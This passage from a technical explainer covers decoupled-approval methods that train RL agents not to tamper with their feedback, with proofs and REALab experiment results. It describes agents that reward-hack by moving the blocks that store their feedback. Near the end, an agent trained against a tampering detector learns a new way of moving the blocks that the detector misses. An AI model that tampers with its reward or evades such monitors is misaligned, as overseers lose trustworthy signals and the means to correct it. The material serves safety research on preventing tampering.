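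Subtracting this baseline is legitimate only because approval is decoupled. The next state depends on the taken action, which is independent of the query action, so the baseline meets Han and Hu's condition. Under coupled approval, all the feedback that arrives after tampering would be about tampering, so its average would be 10, and subtracting that from 10 would leave zero. The intended action would likewise give 1 minus 1, so the agent would learn nothing.

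Uesato and colleagues' PPO agents use a value baseline that the network predicts from its own activations in the current state, rather than a next-state baseline. This can account for an offset that is visible and already in place when the agent acts, but not one that the action causes. In their 3D environment, random movements often shifted the feedback by a constant amount for the rest of an episode, which they describe as adding noise without affecting the advantage estimate. A next-state baseline might have reduced the noise further, but it would have to learn the offsets from experience, which is possible only where the agent's observations reveal them.

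### Two kinds of incentive

Proposition 7 is an equality between updates, which does not by itself establish what the agent ends up doing. Uesato and colleagues define two properties that connect updates to behavior.

An algorithm has *aligned update incentives* if, in every state and at every step, the expected update does not lower expected approval in that state. Formally, $\bar R(\bar\theta_{t+1}) \ge \bar R(\theta_t)$, where $\bar R(\theta)$ is the expected approval of an action drawn from $\pi_\theta$ in state $s$, and $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ is the average parameters after the update.

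An algorithm has *aligned convergence incentives* if its policies converge, with probability one, to an approval-optimal policy. This property concerns the end of training and is much harder to prove.

Corollary 8 establishes aligned update incentives for a simple family of policies. Take two fixed policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let the agent learn only the weight $w$ that the first one gets, which a single parameter $z$ controls:

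$$\pi_z = w\,\pi_1 + (1-w)\,\pi_2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

By Proposition 7, the corruption drops out of the expected update. The expected approval of the mixture is the weighted average of $\bar R(\pi_1)$ and $\bar R(\pi_2)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is

$$w(1-w)\,\big[\bar R(\pi_1) - \bar R(\pi_2)\big]$$

Since $w(1-w)$ is always positive, the expected update gives more weight to whichever policy earns higher approval. It also cannot overshoot, because more weight on the better policy always means more approval. The two-action example is the special case where $\pi_1$ always tampers and $\pi_2$ never does. The bracket is then $0 - 1$ and $w$ is the probability of tampering $p$, which gives $-p(1-p)$ again.

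The corollary is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons.

First, the definition averages the parameters and then evaluates the policy, whereas a real training run makes one noisy update and continues from the result. Suppose the agent in the two-action example tampers 5% of the time and the step size is 0.5. At the averaged parameters it would tamper 4.9% of the time, so the update incentive is aligned. But on one step in 400, the agent samples tampering as both the action it takes and the action it queries, and that update raises the probability of tampering from 5% to 86%. Averaged over all four possible outcomes, the probability after the update is 5.04%, slightly higher than before. Smaller steps or larger batches fix this, as does the next-state baseline, which makes every possible update in this example lower the probability of tampering.

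Second, each update is aligned only for the state in which it happens. The mixture has one weight for all states, so if $\pi_1$ is better in the kitchen and $\pi_2$ is better in the office, an update in the kitchen makes the agent worse in the office. Uncorrupted training has this problem too, so decoupling doesn't cause it, but it becomes important once a neural network shares its parameters across millions of states.

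### What remains unproved

For convergence, Uesato and colleagues rely on existing results about policy gradients. Under the conditions of a theorem that Sutton and colleagues proved in 2000, the gradient goes to zero, so training stops where no small change to the parameters improves approval. If expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, that point is the global maximum, and DA-PG has aligned convergence incentives. Deep networks do not satisfy this concavity condition, and Uesato and colleagues claim no convergence result for them. Even the two-action example does not satisfy it, because $1-p$ is an S-shaped function of $z$.

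*Small steps no more* (2025) studies the *bandit* problem, which has a single state and a fixed average reward for each action. It proves that a policy with one logit per action, trained by the plain stochastic policy gradient, converges to the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate, provided that rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute their logits linearly from features of the actions, under conditions on those features.

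Neither theorem applies directly to DA-PG, because the average feedback for an action is not fixed under decoupled approval. It includes the average offset, which changes as the agent tampers more or less often. This change is the same for every action and drops out of the expected update, so extending the theorems to DA-PG in a single state seems plausible. Extending them to a deep network that acts in many states would be much harder, even without corruption.

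Convergence in the limit also doesn't tell us how long the agent takes to converge. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the total reward lost while the agent learns, but only for learning rates that shrink with the square of the smallest gap between the best action and any other. Corruption increases the noise in approval without changing the gaps between actions. If designers scale the feedback down to limit this noise, they also shrink the gaps, and must lower the learning rate for the bound to hold.

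A more practical problem is that the deep agents did not use the update in Proposition 7. They used PPO, which collects a batch of experience with an old policy and then takes several gradient steps on it. For each sample, PPO computes the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(k \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(k \mid s)$ and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

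where $A$ is the *advantage*, here the observed feedback minus the baseline. Uesato and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.2$. A sample stops contributing once the policy has moved more than 20% in the direction that the sample favors. This keeps the policy from changing too much on the evidence of one batch.

On the first gradient step all ratios equal 1, so nothing is clipped and the offset cancels as before. On later steps the cancellation can fail, because the offset affects the sign of $A$, and that sign determines which samples clipping removes from the gradient. Han and Hu make the general point that adding a constant to all rewards can change the gradient once an algorithm clips or truncates the ratios.

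In the two-action example, suppose the old policy had $p = 0.5$, the baseline is 5.5, and a few gradient steps have brought $p$ down to 0.39. The ratios are now 0.78 for tampering and 1.22 for the intended action, both just outside the permitted range. Without corruption, the baseline would be 0.5 and every sample would drop out, so the gradient would be zero. With corruption, only the samples that pushed away from tampering drop out, so the expected gradient is about $+1.07$, toward more tampering.

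This is less alarming than it looks, because if $p$ had risen to 0.61 instead, the remaining samples would push it back down, with a gradient of about $-1.31$. Clipping combined with corruption keeps the policy close to the old one until the next batch, and inside the permitted range the expected gradient still points away from tampering. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training on noisy rewards, describes the same pattern, in which noise cancels the expected gradient inside the range but a gradient outside it can still point back in. It also warns that substituting the average advantage into the clipped objective is generally invalid, and a simple extension of Proposition 7 would need that substitution.

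How much this matters depends on how often clipping occurs. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the probability that a ratio reaches the edge of the range by $\sqrt{2\kappa}/\epsilon$. Here $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much they differ. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.0002$, at most 10% of samples reach the edge.

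The closest experimental evidence comes from language models. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with coin-flip rewards that were independent of the model's answer. For the learner, such a reward resembles an offset that is independent of the query action. In their main training setup, clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens, and by their estimate the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The bias from clipping gave the model no useful learning signal, but it did affect the policy, which became steadily more deterministic with clipping and more random without it.

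If the same happens under decoupled approval, clipped noise could make an agent commit more firmly to whatever it already tends to do. That would be bad if the agent often tampers, though harmless if it seldom does. This is speculative, because Chen and colleagues' rewards contained no information about the right answer, whereas approval does. A next-state baseline would again help, because it removes the offset from $A$ before clipping.

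### The approver need not notice tampering

The proof doesn't require the approval $\delta$ to contain information about the corruption function $c$. In the two-action example, tampering has an approval of 0 because it does nothing for the task. The approver might not know that it affects the feedback. Uesato and colleagues call such an approver *tampering-agnostic* and consider this property important because a supervisor can hardly be expected to recognize every form of tampering.

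If the approver does notice tampering and lowers its approval of it by a penalty $P$, the expected update under coupled approval becomes $(9-P)\,p(1-p)$, so $P$ must exceed 9 before training discourages tampering. If the agent discovers a button worth 100 points, $P$ must exceed 99. If it discovers a way to tamper that the approver does not recognize, the penalty is zero and the update includes the full corruption. Under decoupled approval the expected update is $-(1+P)\,p(1-p)$, which is negative even at $P = 0$ and does not depend on the size of the offset.

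This is why Uesato and colleagues describe the method as robust to scale. It works even if the supervisor doesn't stay ahead of the agent's abilities, as long as new kinds of tampering still add the same amount to every answer.

However, an agnostic approver does not teach the agent to avoid tampering. If it gave both actions an approval of 1, the expected decoupled update would be zero, and any preference the agent developed between them would come from noise. If tampering were a convenient step in the task and the approver rated it above the alternative, DA-PG would reinforce it. Proposition 7 guarantees only that the agent learns, on average, as it would from uncorrupted approval, so it also learns from any mistakes in that approval.

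Uesato and colleagues therefore see penalties for detected tampering as complementing decoupling. In the two-action example, a penalty of 4 makes the expected update away from tampering five times as large. If the approver misses the tampering, the expected update still points away from it.

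## Why does the Q-learning version need a correction?

DA-PG learns from feedback collected under its current policy, where the corruption cancels on average. Q-learning keeps a running estimate for each action, which mixes feedback from many policies. If the agent tampers more in some periods than in others, the estimates for different actions can contain different amounts of corruption. Uesato and colleagues found that this alone can make a decoupled Q-learning agent learn to tamper. They prevent it by changing the learning rate.

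### The algorithm

With $\gamma = 0$, the term for the next state disappears from the Q-learning update, so $Q(s,k)$ is just an estimate of the feedback for action $k$ in state $s$. DA-QL starts every estimate at zero and keeps a count $M(s)$ of its visits to each state. It draws actions from *ε-greedy* policies, which pick the action with the highest Q-value except that, with probability $\epsilon$, they pick one at random. On each visit to $s$, the algorithm does the following:

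1. It draws the taken action with $\epsilon = 1/M(s)$.
2. It draws the query action $k$ independently from a second policy, $\pi_K$, with $\epsilon = \max(1/M(s),\ \alpha_{\text{init}}|\mathcal A|)$. Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a small constant.
3. It receives the observed feedback $\tilde d$ and sets the learning rate to $\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}} / \big(M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)\big)$.
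4. It updates $Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d$.

The correction is the division by $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ in step 3, a form of *importance sampling*, which gives rare samples more weight to make up for their rarity. Suppose there are two actions and $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.1$. By the hundredth visit, the agent asks about its less favored action 10% of the time, with a learning rate of 0.01, and about its favored action 90% of the time, with a learning rate of about 0.0011. Multiplying each rate by how often it applies gives 0.001 for both actions.

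DA-QL uses separate exploration rates for queries and actions because dividing by a tiny query probability would produce huge updates. It never lets the probability of a query fall below $\alpha_{\text{init}}$, so the learning rate never exceeds 1. Because queries are decoupled from actions, the agent can keep asking about tampering long after it has almost stopped tampering. At the hundredth visit, for example, it takes its less favored action only 0.5% of the time but still asks about that action 10% of the time.

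Ordinary Q-learning does not have this option, and the problem has long been known there. Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, call it *policy-bias* because the speed at which an action's value changes depends on how often the agent chooses the action. They describe algorithms from 2005 and 2010 that already divided the learning rate by the action's probability, $\pi$. The 2010 algorithm capped the result, which disabled the correction for the rarest actions, where it matters most. Abdallah and Kaisers instead repeat an update $1/\pi$ times, or use a formula that approximates the repetition. For DA-QL, an approximation would leave a little of the problem, since the convergence proof requires exactly equal average learning rates.

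### Correct differences between shifted values

Proposition 9 describes the average update. Let $\xi_t(k) = Q_{t+1}(s,k) - Q_t(s,k)$ be the change in an action's value, and let $H_t$ be everything that has happened up to the current state, before the agent draws its two actions. Under additive query-independent corruption,

$$\mathbb E[\xi_t(k) \mid H_t] = h_1\big(\delta(s,k) - Q_t(s,k)\big) + h_2$$

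where $h_1 = \alpha_{\text{init}}/M(s)$ is the average learning rate and $h_2$ is that rate times the average offset. Neither depends on $k$. On average, then, each value moves toward the true approval plus a common shift, and all of them move at the same rate. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another removes $h_2$. If the supervisor prefers $k_1$ to $k_2$, the average update therefore raises $Q(s,k_1)$ relative to $Q(s,k_2)$, unless $Q(s,k_1)$ is already higher.

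Proposition 10 concerns the end of training. For any two actions $k$ and $k'$, the quantity

$$\Delta_t = \big(Q_t(s,k) - Q_t(s,k')\big) - \big(\delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')\big)$$

converges to zero with probability one. The differences between Q-values become equal to the differences in true approval, so the action with the highest Q-value is in the end the one that the supervisor likes best.

The proof adapts the one that Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh published for ordinary Q-learning in 1993. It has three steps:

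- **The average error shrinks.** The offset enters $\Delta_t$ multiplied by the difference between the two actions' learning rates. These rates have the same average, and the offset is independent of the query, so the product averages to zero. What remains is $\mathbb E[\Delta_{t+1} \mid H_t] = (1-h_1)\,\Delta_t$.
- **The steps have suitable sizes.** The average learning rates fall like $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ Their sum is infinite, which is enough to remove any initial error, but the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise dies out.
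- **The noise is bounded.** This holds because no query has a probability below $\alpha_{\text{init}}$.

The Q-values can stay wrong. In the mail example, an agent that has learned to answer the mail still leaves the score button down 10% of the time by accident, which adds an average of 1 point to every answer. Its Q-values settle at 9 and 3 instead of the true scores of 8 and 2. This does no harm under myopic optimization, because the agent only compares actions within one state.

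This is a stronger guarantee than the one for DA-PG, which needs expected approval to be a concave function of the parameters. But it covers only a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and the infinite sum requires the agent to keep returning to the state. Convergence can also be very slow. The formula for the average error implies that after $n$ visits the error is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha_{\text{init}}}$. With ten actions, $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ can be at most 0.1, because at that point every query is already random. At 0.1, halving the average error takes about a thousand times as many visits as the agent has made so far.

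### How two independent draws become correlated

Without the correction, every query gets the same learning rate, $\alpha_{\text{init}}/M(s)$. Uesato and colleagues tried this on the two-action example, with approvals of 1 for the intended action and 0 for tampering, and 10 extra points after tampering. The average answer was 1 point higher for the intended action than for tampering at every step, yet tampering had the higher Q-value at almost all steps.

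The paper attributes this to *confounding*, which occurs when two things are correlated because they share a cause, in this case the policy. The two draws are independent at any given moment but correlated over a whole training run, because a policy that favors tampering makes the agent both tamper more and ask about tampering more. Answers about tampering therefore arrive mostly in periods when the feedback is corrupt.

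The paper explains the effect in words and plots. This example, which is not from the paper, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose training alternates between two equally long phases, and the agent tampers 10% of the time in one and 90% of the time in the other. In each phase, it asks about tampering as often as it tampers.

| | Average offset | Share of queries about tampering | Average answer about tampering | Average answer about the intended action |
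|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase with 10% tampering | 1 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Phase with 90% tampering | 9 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| Average over all answers | | | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Average weighted by 1/probability of the query | | | 5 | 6 |

The intended action scores 1 point higher than tampering in both phases. But nine tenths of the answers about tampering come from the corrupt phase, while nine tenths of the answers about the intended action come from the cleaner one, so tampering averages 5.4 points higher overall. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its query's probability makes the two phases count equally for both actions and restores the intended action's true 1-point lead.

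This kind of reversal, where one option is better in every subgroup but worse in the total, is called Simpson's paradox. It can arise in website experiments when experimenters show a new version of a page to a small share of visitors and gradually increase the share. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, which draws on experience at Microsoft, warns that this makes it easy to pick the wrong version.

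The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) describes a related case, an experiment comparing versions of a website. It is not strictly Simpson's paradox, because each version suits a different kind of visitor. Frequent visitors tend to arrive early in the experiment and occasional ones late. An algorithm that kept sending more visitors to whichever version seemed better usually picked the worse one, and in 267 of 300 simulations it got fewer sign-ups than a fixed split would have. For experiments that change each version's share of visitors in a few stages, the blog's remedy is again a weighted average.

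A website's visitors change regardless of what the experimenters do, but the DA-QL agent creates the good and bad periods itself. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a broader class of such effects, called *policy confounding*, in which an agent's own behavior helps produce the spurious correlations it learns from. According to *Breaking Habits* (2025), the resulting shortcuts work only along the paths the agent usually follows. In DA-QL, the spurious correlation is between the question and the corruption, and it can keep the agent on a bad path indefinitely.

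### Why the agent goes back to tampering

In the paper's simulation, the Q-values determine when the agent tampers, so the phases depend on what the agent has learned. Both Q-values start at 5, and their plot has a sawtooth shape.

While tampering has the higher value, the agent mostly tampers. The corrupted answers are 10 for tampering and 11 for the intended action, but the agent rarely asks about the intended action, so the value of that action rises slowly. Once it exceeds the value of tampering, the agent switches to the intended action and the corruption stops. The agent now asks mostly about the intended action and gets answers of 1, so the value of that action drops quickly. The value of tampering stays near 10 because the agent seldom asks about it, so tampering soon has the higher value again.

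As a rough calculation, suppose both values are near 10, and the agent always takes its favored action but asks about the other one 10% of the time. On average, each step of tampering raises the value of the intended action by $0.1 \times (11 - 10) = 0.1$ times the learning rate, and each step of good behavior lowers it by $0.9 \times (10 - 1) = 8.1$ times the learning rate. It takes about eighty steps of tampering to regain the value lost in one step of good behavior, so the agent favors the intended action only about 1% of the time.

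The correction breaks this cycle because it makes both values change at the same average rate. When the agent switches to the intended action, the few answers about tampering are 0 and get more weight. Both values fall together, the intended action's toward 1 and tampering's toward 0, and on average the gap between them grows in favor of the intended action.

### Initial values and the 100 runs

An uncorrected agent does not always end up in the sawtooth pattern. If the Q-value starts at 0 for the intended action and −1 for tampering, the agent seldom tampers early on, so the feedback it gets is mostly uncorrupted and reinforces the intended action. Uesato and colleagues report that uncorrected DA-QL frequently learns the desired behavior from this start. Coupled Q-learning still learns to tamper right away, because a single exploratory act of tampering returns feedback of 10.

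To see how much this matters, they ran each Q-learning method 100 times, drawing the initial Q-values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. They counted the runs in which the agent favored the intended action more than 80% of the time. For comparison, the last two rows give results from the earlier policy-gradient runs, which started from the same distribution.

| Method | Runs favoring the intended action more than 80% of the time |
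|---|---|
| DA-QL | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Coupled Q-learning | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Coupled policy gradient | 0% |

In the remaining 2% of runs, DA-QL still favored the intended action more than half the time. For the uncorrected version, the outcome depended on the starting values. Roughly, to avoid tampering, the agent has to start with a value for tampering that is below its value for the intended action and also below 1, which is what the intended action earns when the agent isn't tampering. If tampering starts at 3 and the intended action starts higher, the intended action's value will fall below 3 as it moves toward 1, and the agent will begin to tamper before it has asked about tampering often enough to correct its value.

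Uesato and colleagues find the 15% somewhat reassuring because tampering may be unlikely under the initial policy in many real tasks, especially if designers build checks against it into the training environment. Decoupling without the correction could then be enough. Using the correction is still much safer, although the theorem does not extend to deep networks. In the 3D environment, the correction reduced tampering, but not to the level of an agent trained on secure rewards.

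### The same feedback can produce different behavior

Much earlier work on tampering starts from a utility function and asks what an agent that maximizes it would do. Uesato and colleagues argue that for a learning algorithm, part of the problem is finding out what it maximizes, if anything. DA-QL can converge to opposite behavior with and without the correction, even though both versions have the same feedback function, discount factor and supervisor. A causal diagram of a single step wouldn't reveal the difference, because the query has no effect on the corruption in either version. Uesato and colleagues therefore treat the algorithm as a random process and derive its incentives from the updates. They regard this as a complement to more abstract methods, which are better at suggesting designs in the first place.

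*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose supervisor sometimes overrides their actions. It compares training objectives that all lead to the same optimal policy when nobody interferes. With overrides, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without them, so it has no incentive to evade the supervisor. Evolution strategies, which keep whatever policies earn the most reward, do have that incentive. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, ignores the overrides if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, but not if they use the action that was executed.

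In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found confounding through the policy in a setting with no corrupt feedback. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point, so an agent with $\gamma = 0$ should defect. A plain policy-gradient agent almost always did, but Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0, and to defect after defecting, which earns −0.5, so cooperation can look at least as good as defection.

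Krueger and colleagues also got the policy-gradient agent to cooperate by adding *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This kind of selection could also undo decoupled approval. In the two-action example, observed feedback averages $1 + 9p$ for an agent that tampers with probability $p$, so an agent that tampers 90% of the time scores 9.1, while one that tampers 10% of the time scores 1.9. If designers train several DA-PG agents and keep the one with the highest observed feedback, they will select for tampering, even though no single update rewarded it.

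## What happened when agents were given the chance to tamper?

The proofs for DA-PG and DA-QL cover average updates and tables of values. Uesato and colleagues tested whether decoupling also works with neural networks by training agents in REALab, the simulated 3D environment from the companion paper, where agents could pick up and carry away the objects that stored their feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents tampered in most episodes. DA-PG agents tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from it. As far as Uesato and colleagues know, this was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in agents with neural-network policies.

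### Feedback stored in movable blocks

REALab sends all feedback through *registers*, physical objects in the simulated world that store a number in their position, whereas a standard simulator passes the reward straight to the learning algorithm. The agent can push, throw or carry these registers. At each step, a *feedback provider*, a program that acts as the supervisor, writes a value to a register. The simulation moves forward, and the learning algorithm reads whatever value the register then holds.

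The experiments used registers made of two blocks, a *base block* and an *offset block*. The stored value is the distance between them along one axis. To write a 3, the feedback provider puts the offset block 3 units from the base block's original position. To read the register, the algorithm measures the current distance between the two blocks.

This difference between writing and reading allows two kinds of tampering. Suppose the true feedback is 3 at every step. If the agent pushes the offset block 5 units outward, the algorithm reads 8, but the next write puts the block back and the reading returns to 3. If the agent instead drags the base block 5 units the other way, the algorithm again reads 8, and every later reading is also 5 too high because each write still places the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

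In REALab, the corruption function follows from the simulated physics, whereas a corrupt feedback MDP requires someone to decide in advance which corruptions are possible. REALab also lets the agent corrupt the information that the supervisor relies on, which the MDP formalism leaves out. For example, a *score meter* counts the apples an agent has collected and reports the count to the feedback provider through its own register, which the agent can also move. The exception is the agent's camera view, which the feedback provider receives directly because a two-block register can hold only a single number.

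### The task and the approver

Most of the results come from a task called *Unlock Door*. The agent sees the world in first person and walks around a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. A locked side room holds a large apple worth 10 points, and standing on a sensor opens the door. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples, visit the sensor, and then take the large one. The registers are in the same world, and moving them earns no points.

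The approver was a neural network, since no person could have answered so many queries. Uesato and colleagues first trained a Q-learning agent on the same task with direct access to the true rewards. They call this the *non-embedded* agent because its feedback is not part of the world it acts in. Its network estimates the total reward that follows each action, and they turned these estimates into approval by subtracting their average over all actions:

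$$\delta(s,k) = Q(s,k) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{k'} Q(s,k')$$

An action of average value gets an approval of 0. This approver is tampering-agnostic because its training rewards came only from apples. It rates moving a block by whether that helps or delays collecting apples.

Each approval agent trained for eight hours on two TPU cores, specialized chips for neural networks, with 80 copies gathering experience in parallel. Standard RL agents, which learned from ordinary rewards read off a register, trained for 24 hours. After training, Uesato and colleagues froze each policy and measured its behavior over 5,000 episodes. The results are averages over two training runs per method, each with a different random seed.

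The experiments measured performance by the true return, the points that the agent actually collected. An episode counted as tampering if the value written to the feedback register and the value read from it differed by more than 10.0 at any moment.

This measure does not separate deliberate tampering from accidents. An agent with no incentive to tamper may still bump into a block, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in *REALab* that they have no principled way to tell the two apart. They recommend comparing each agent's corruption and performance with a baseline agent's. For Unlock Door, the natural baseline is the non-embedded agent, which cannot gain anything from moving a register.

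The threshold of 10.0 is also high for approval agents. The whole task is worth about 15 points, and a single motor command rarely changes that by much. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a wasted step reduces the remaining value by about 1%, or 0.15 points at most. A corruption of 1 point could easily outweigh such a difference in approval, but it would not count as tampering, so the reported rates include only large corruptions.

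### The results on Unlock Door

| Method | Did it learn from registers? | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | Yes | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with tampering detector | Yes | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled Q-learning | Yes | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | Yes | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | Yes | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled policy gradient | Yes | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | Yes | 6% | 13.7 |
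| Non-embedded | No | 6% | 14.8 |
| Non-embedded with tampering detector | No | 2% | 14.4 |
| Offline imitation | No | 8% | 14.0 |
| DAgger (imitation) | No | 8% | 14.0 |

The Standard RL agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off. The two-block design explains why this produces such a high observed return. With 400 steps left in an episode, moving the base block by 10 units adds 4,000 points to that return, while collecting all the apples adds about 15. Uesato and colleagues report that the returns this agent learned from were roughly 300 times larger than in the non-embedded setup.

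The agent did badly even in the 22% of episodes that did not count as tampering. If all of its apples had come from those episodes, it would have averaged only about 4.5 points in them. It had almost completely given up the task, and in some of those episodes it presumably tried to tamper but did not move the feedback far enough to cross the threshold.

The non-embedded agent tampered in 6% of episodes, and the two imitation agents in 8%. None of the three learned from registers, so these rates show roughly how often a competent agent disturbs a register by accident. DA-PG's rate was at the bottom of this range. Coupled policy gradient's rate was 12 percentage points above the non-embedded agent's, so decoupling removed all of the measurable excess tampering.

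For Q-learning, decoupled approval closed only part of the gap between the coupled agent and the non-embedded agent, which was 20 points. Decoupling without the importance-sampling correction reduced the gap by 7 points, and adding the correction reduced it by another 7, leaving decoupled-approval Q-learning (DA-QL) 6 points above the non-embedded agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with a neural network than with a table of values, though they do not rule out other explanations.

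With 5,000 episodes, the sampling error in a tampering rate is well under one percentage point, so the main uncertainty in these differences is how much training runs vary. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, except for Standard RL, whose rate varied by 20 points across three runs. Returns on Unlock Door varied by less than 1 point for every agent.

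Judged against the variation between seeds, the 12-percentage-point gap in tampering between DA-PG and coupled policy gradient is real, but the 0.3-point gap in return could easily be noise. So the experiment gives good evidence that decoupling made the policy-gradient agent tamper less, but no evidence that it made the agent better at collecting apples. For Q-learning, the gaps of 14 percentage points in tampering and 2.4 points in return are both well outside the variation between seeds. The correction's own contribution of 7 percentage points in tampering and 1.7 points in return is also outside it.

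Two runs are enough to show a typical difference this large, but they could easily miss rare failures. In the two-action simulations, 5 of 100 DA-PG runs failed to settle firmly on the intended action. If the 3D agents failed at the same rate, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in two runs.

The imitation agents' scores in the table look similar to those of decoupled approval, but the comparison is unfair because the imitation agents were trained with demonstrator actions that reached the algorithm securely. These agents learn to copy a demonstrator's actions. In the offline version, the demonstrator chooses every action during training. In the DAgger version, the agent chooses 90% of them itself, which gives it practice in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

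When Uesato and colleagues sent the demonstrations through registers instead, DAgger's return fell to about half and offline imitation's to about a quarter. They attribute the drop to the register storing the demonstrator's action as an integer. Random movements shifted that integer by a constant, which changed the action it stood for. The same shifts only add noise to approval. An agent that should have copied action 3 might then have learned action 5 in every situation. The poor scores are therefore better evidence about how REALab stores numbers than about whether imitation learners have an incentive to tamper.

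### What myopia achieves without decoupling

Tampering fell from 78% under Standard RL to 26% under coupled Q-learning and 18% under coupled policy gradient. Uesato and colleagues attribute this drop to myopic optimization, meaning that the coupled agents look only one step ahead. These agents also learn from approval instead of rewards, but the two changes belong together, since an agent that optimized only for the next apple would have no incentive to walk to the sensor.

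The agents' behavior fits the explanation. The coupled agents tampered only when they came across a register on their way to the apples. In one recorded episode, the agent gathers apples until it reaches a register, throws it in a way that produces high observed feedback, and then goes back to the task. It never detours to find a register.

The Standard RL agent gets credit for every later reading that the moved base block inflates, which can make a long walk to the block worthwhile. A coupled agent is myopic and gets credit only for the next reading, so it has no reason to make that walk. Once it is next to a register, though, each further push raises the next reading, and approval differs so little between motor commands that a slight push can outweigh the difference. According to *REALab*, such an agent picks up the register and carries it, choosing each action for its immediate effect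 on the feedback.

This also explains why tampering reduced the coupled policy-gradient agent's return so little. The agent lost some time at the register but then collected nearly as many points as DA-PG. It collected more than DA-QL, which tampered less often, so a designer who looked only at the return would not notice the tampering.

In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world that Farquhar and colleagues built to test MONA, tampering takes several steps to prepare. A camera watches the agent, which can score twice if it first blocks the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from the data that the original team released. An ordinary PPO agent ended with a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With myopic optimization and a perfect approver, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Neither setup used decoupling.

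The theory predicts this contrast with the 18% on Unlock Door. Pushing a register benefits the agent immediately, whereas blocking a camera brings no benefit until later, so a myopic agent has no reason to block one.

Heath also replaced the perfect approver with learned ones, each made of two classifiers. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behavior, the other estimated the probability of hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. The best of these agents never hacked in the tests, but this is little evidence that its approver is safe, because the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, which lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

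Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from their comparison, because how well myopia works on its own depends on the task. In Unlock Door, it depended on where the designers put the registers.

### A tampering detector that stopped working

An obvious alternative to decoupling is to detect tampering and penalize it, which Uesato and colleagues tried with the Standard RL agent. They trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labeled recordings of Standard RL agents, which tampered, and non-embedded agents, which mostly did not. During the new agent's training, the detector estimated the probability that the agent was tampering, and the reward included a penalty proportional to this estimate. The episode ended if the estimate rose above 0.5, so that the agent could not gain enough reward from further tampering to outweigh the penalty.

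The detector caught every episode with tampering by a Standard RL agent it had not seen before, and it triggered in 98% of that agent's episodes overall. Using it as a training signal for the non-embedded agent reduced that agent's tampering from 6% to 2%, while its return stayed high, at 14.4. The detector never ended any of the non-embedded agent's episodes early.

With the detector, the Standard RL agent ended up tampering in 84% of episodes and collecting 1.2 points, no improvement on the 78% and 1.0 points without it. Standard RL varied so much between runs that the increase of 6 percentage points means little. The agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of all episodes. In another 38%, it tampered and the detector fired at some point.

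The agent trained against the detector had found a different way to move the blocks. A Standard RL agent carries one block to where it wants it, but this agent spun around between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. The detector had presumably learned what tampering looked like from the recordings, and this behavior looked different from the tampering in them.

The validation test accurately measured how well the detector recognized tampering by agents that had never been trained against it. Once the penalty became part of the reward, training favored whatever kinds of tampering the detector missed. Agents had a strong incentive to find them, because a displaced base block offered far more points than the apples. Even a very low error rate on old data therefore doesn't show that a detector will work on agents trained against it.

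The same gap did no harm with the non-embedded agent. That agent gained nothing from moving a register, so its training did not reward evading the detector, and the penalty only had to discourage accidents. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining penalties with decoupling, and this comparison is the best experimental support for doing so, though they did not test DA-PG or DA-QL with this detector.

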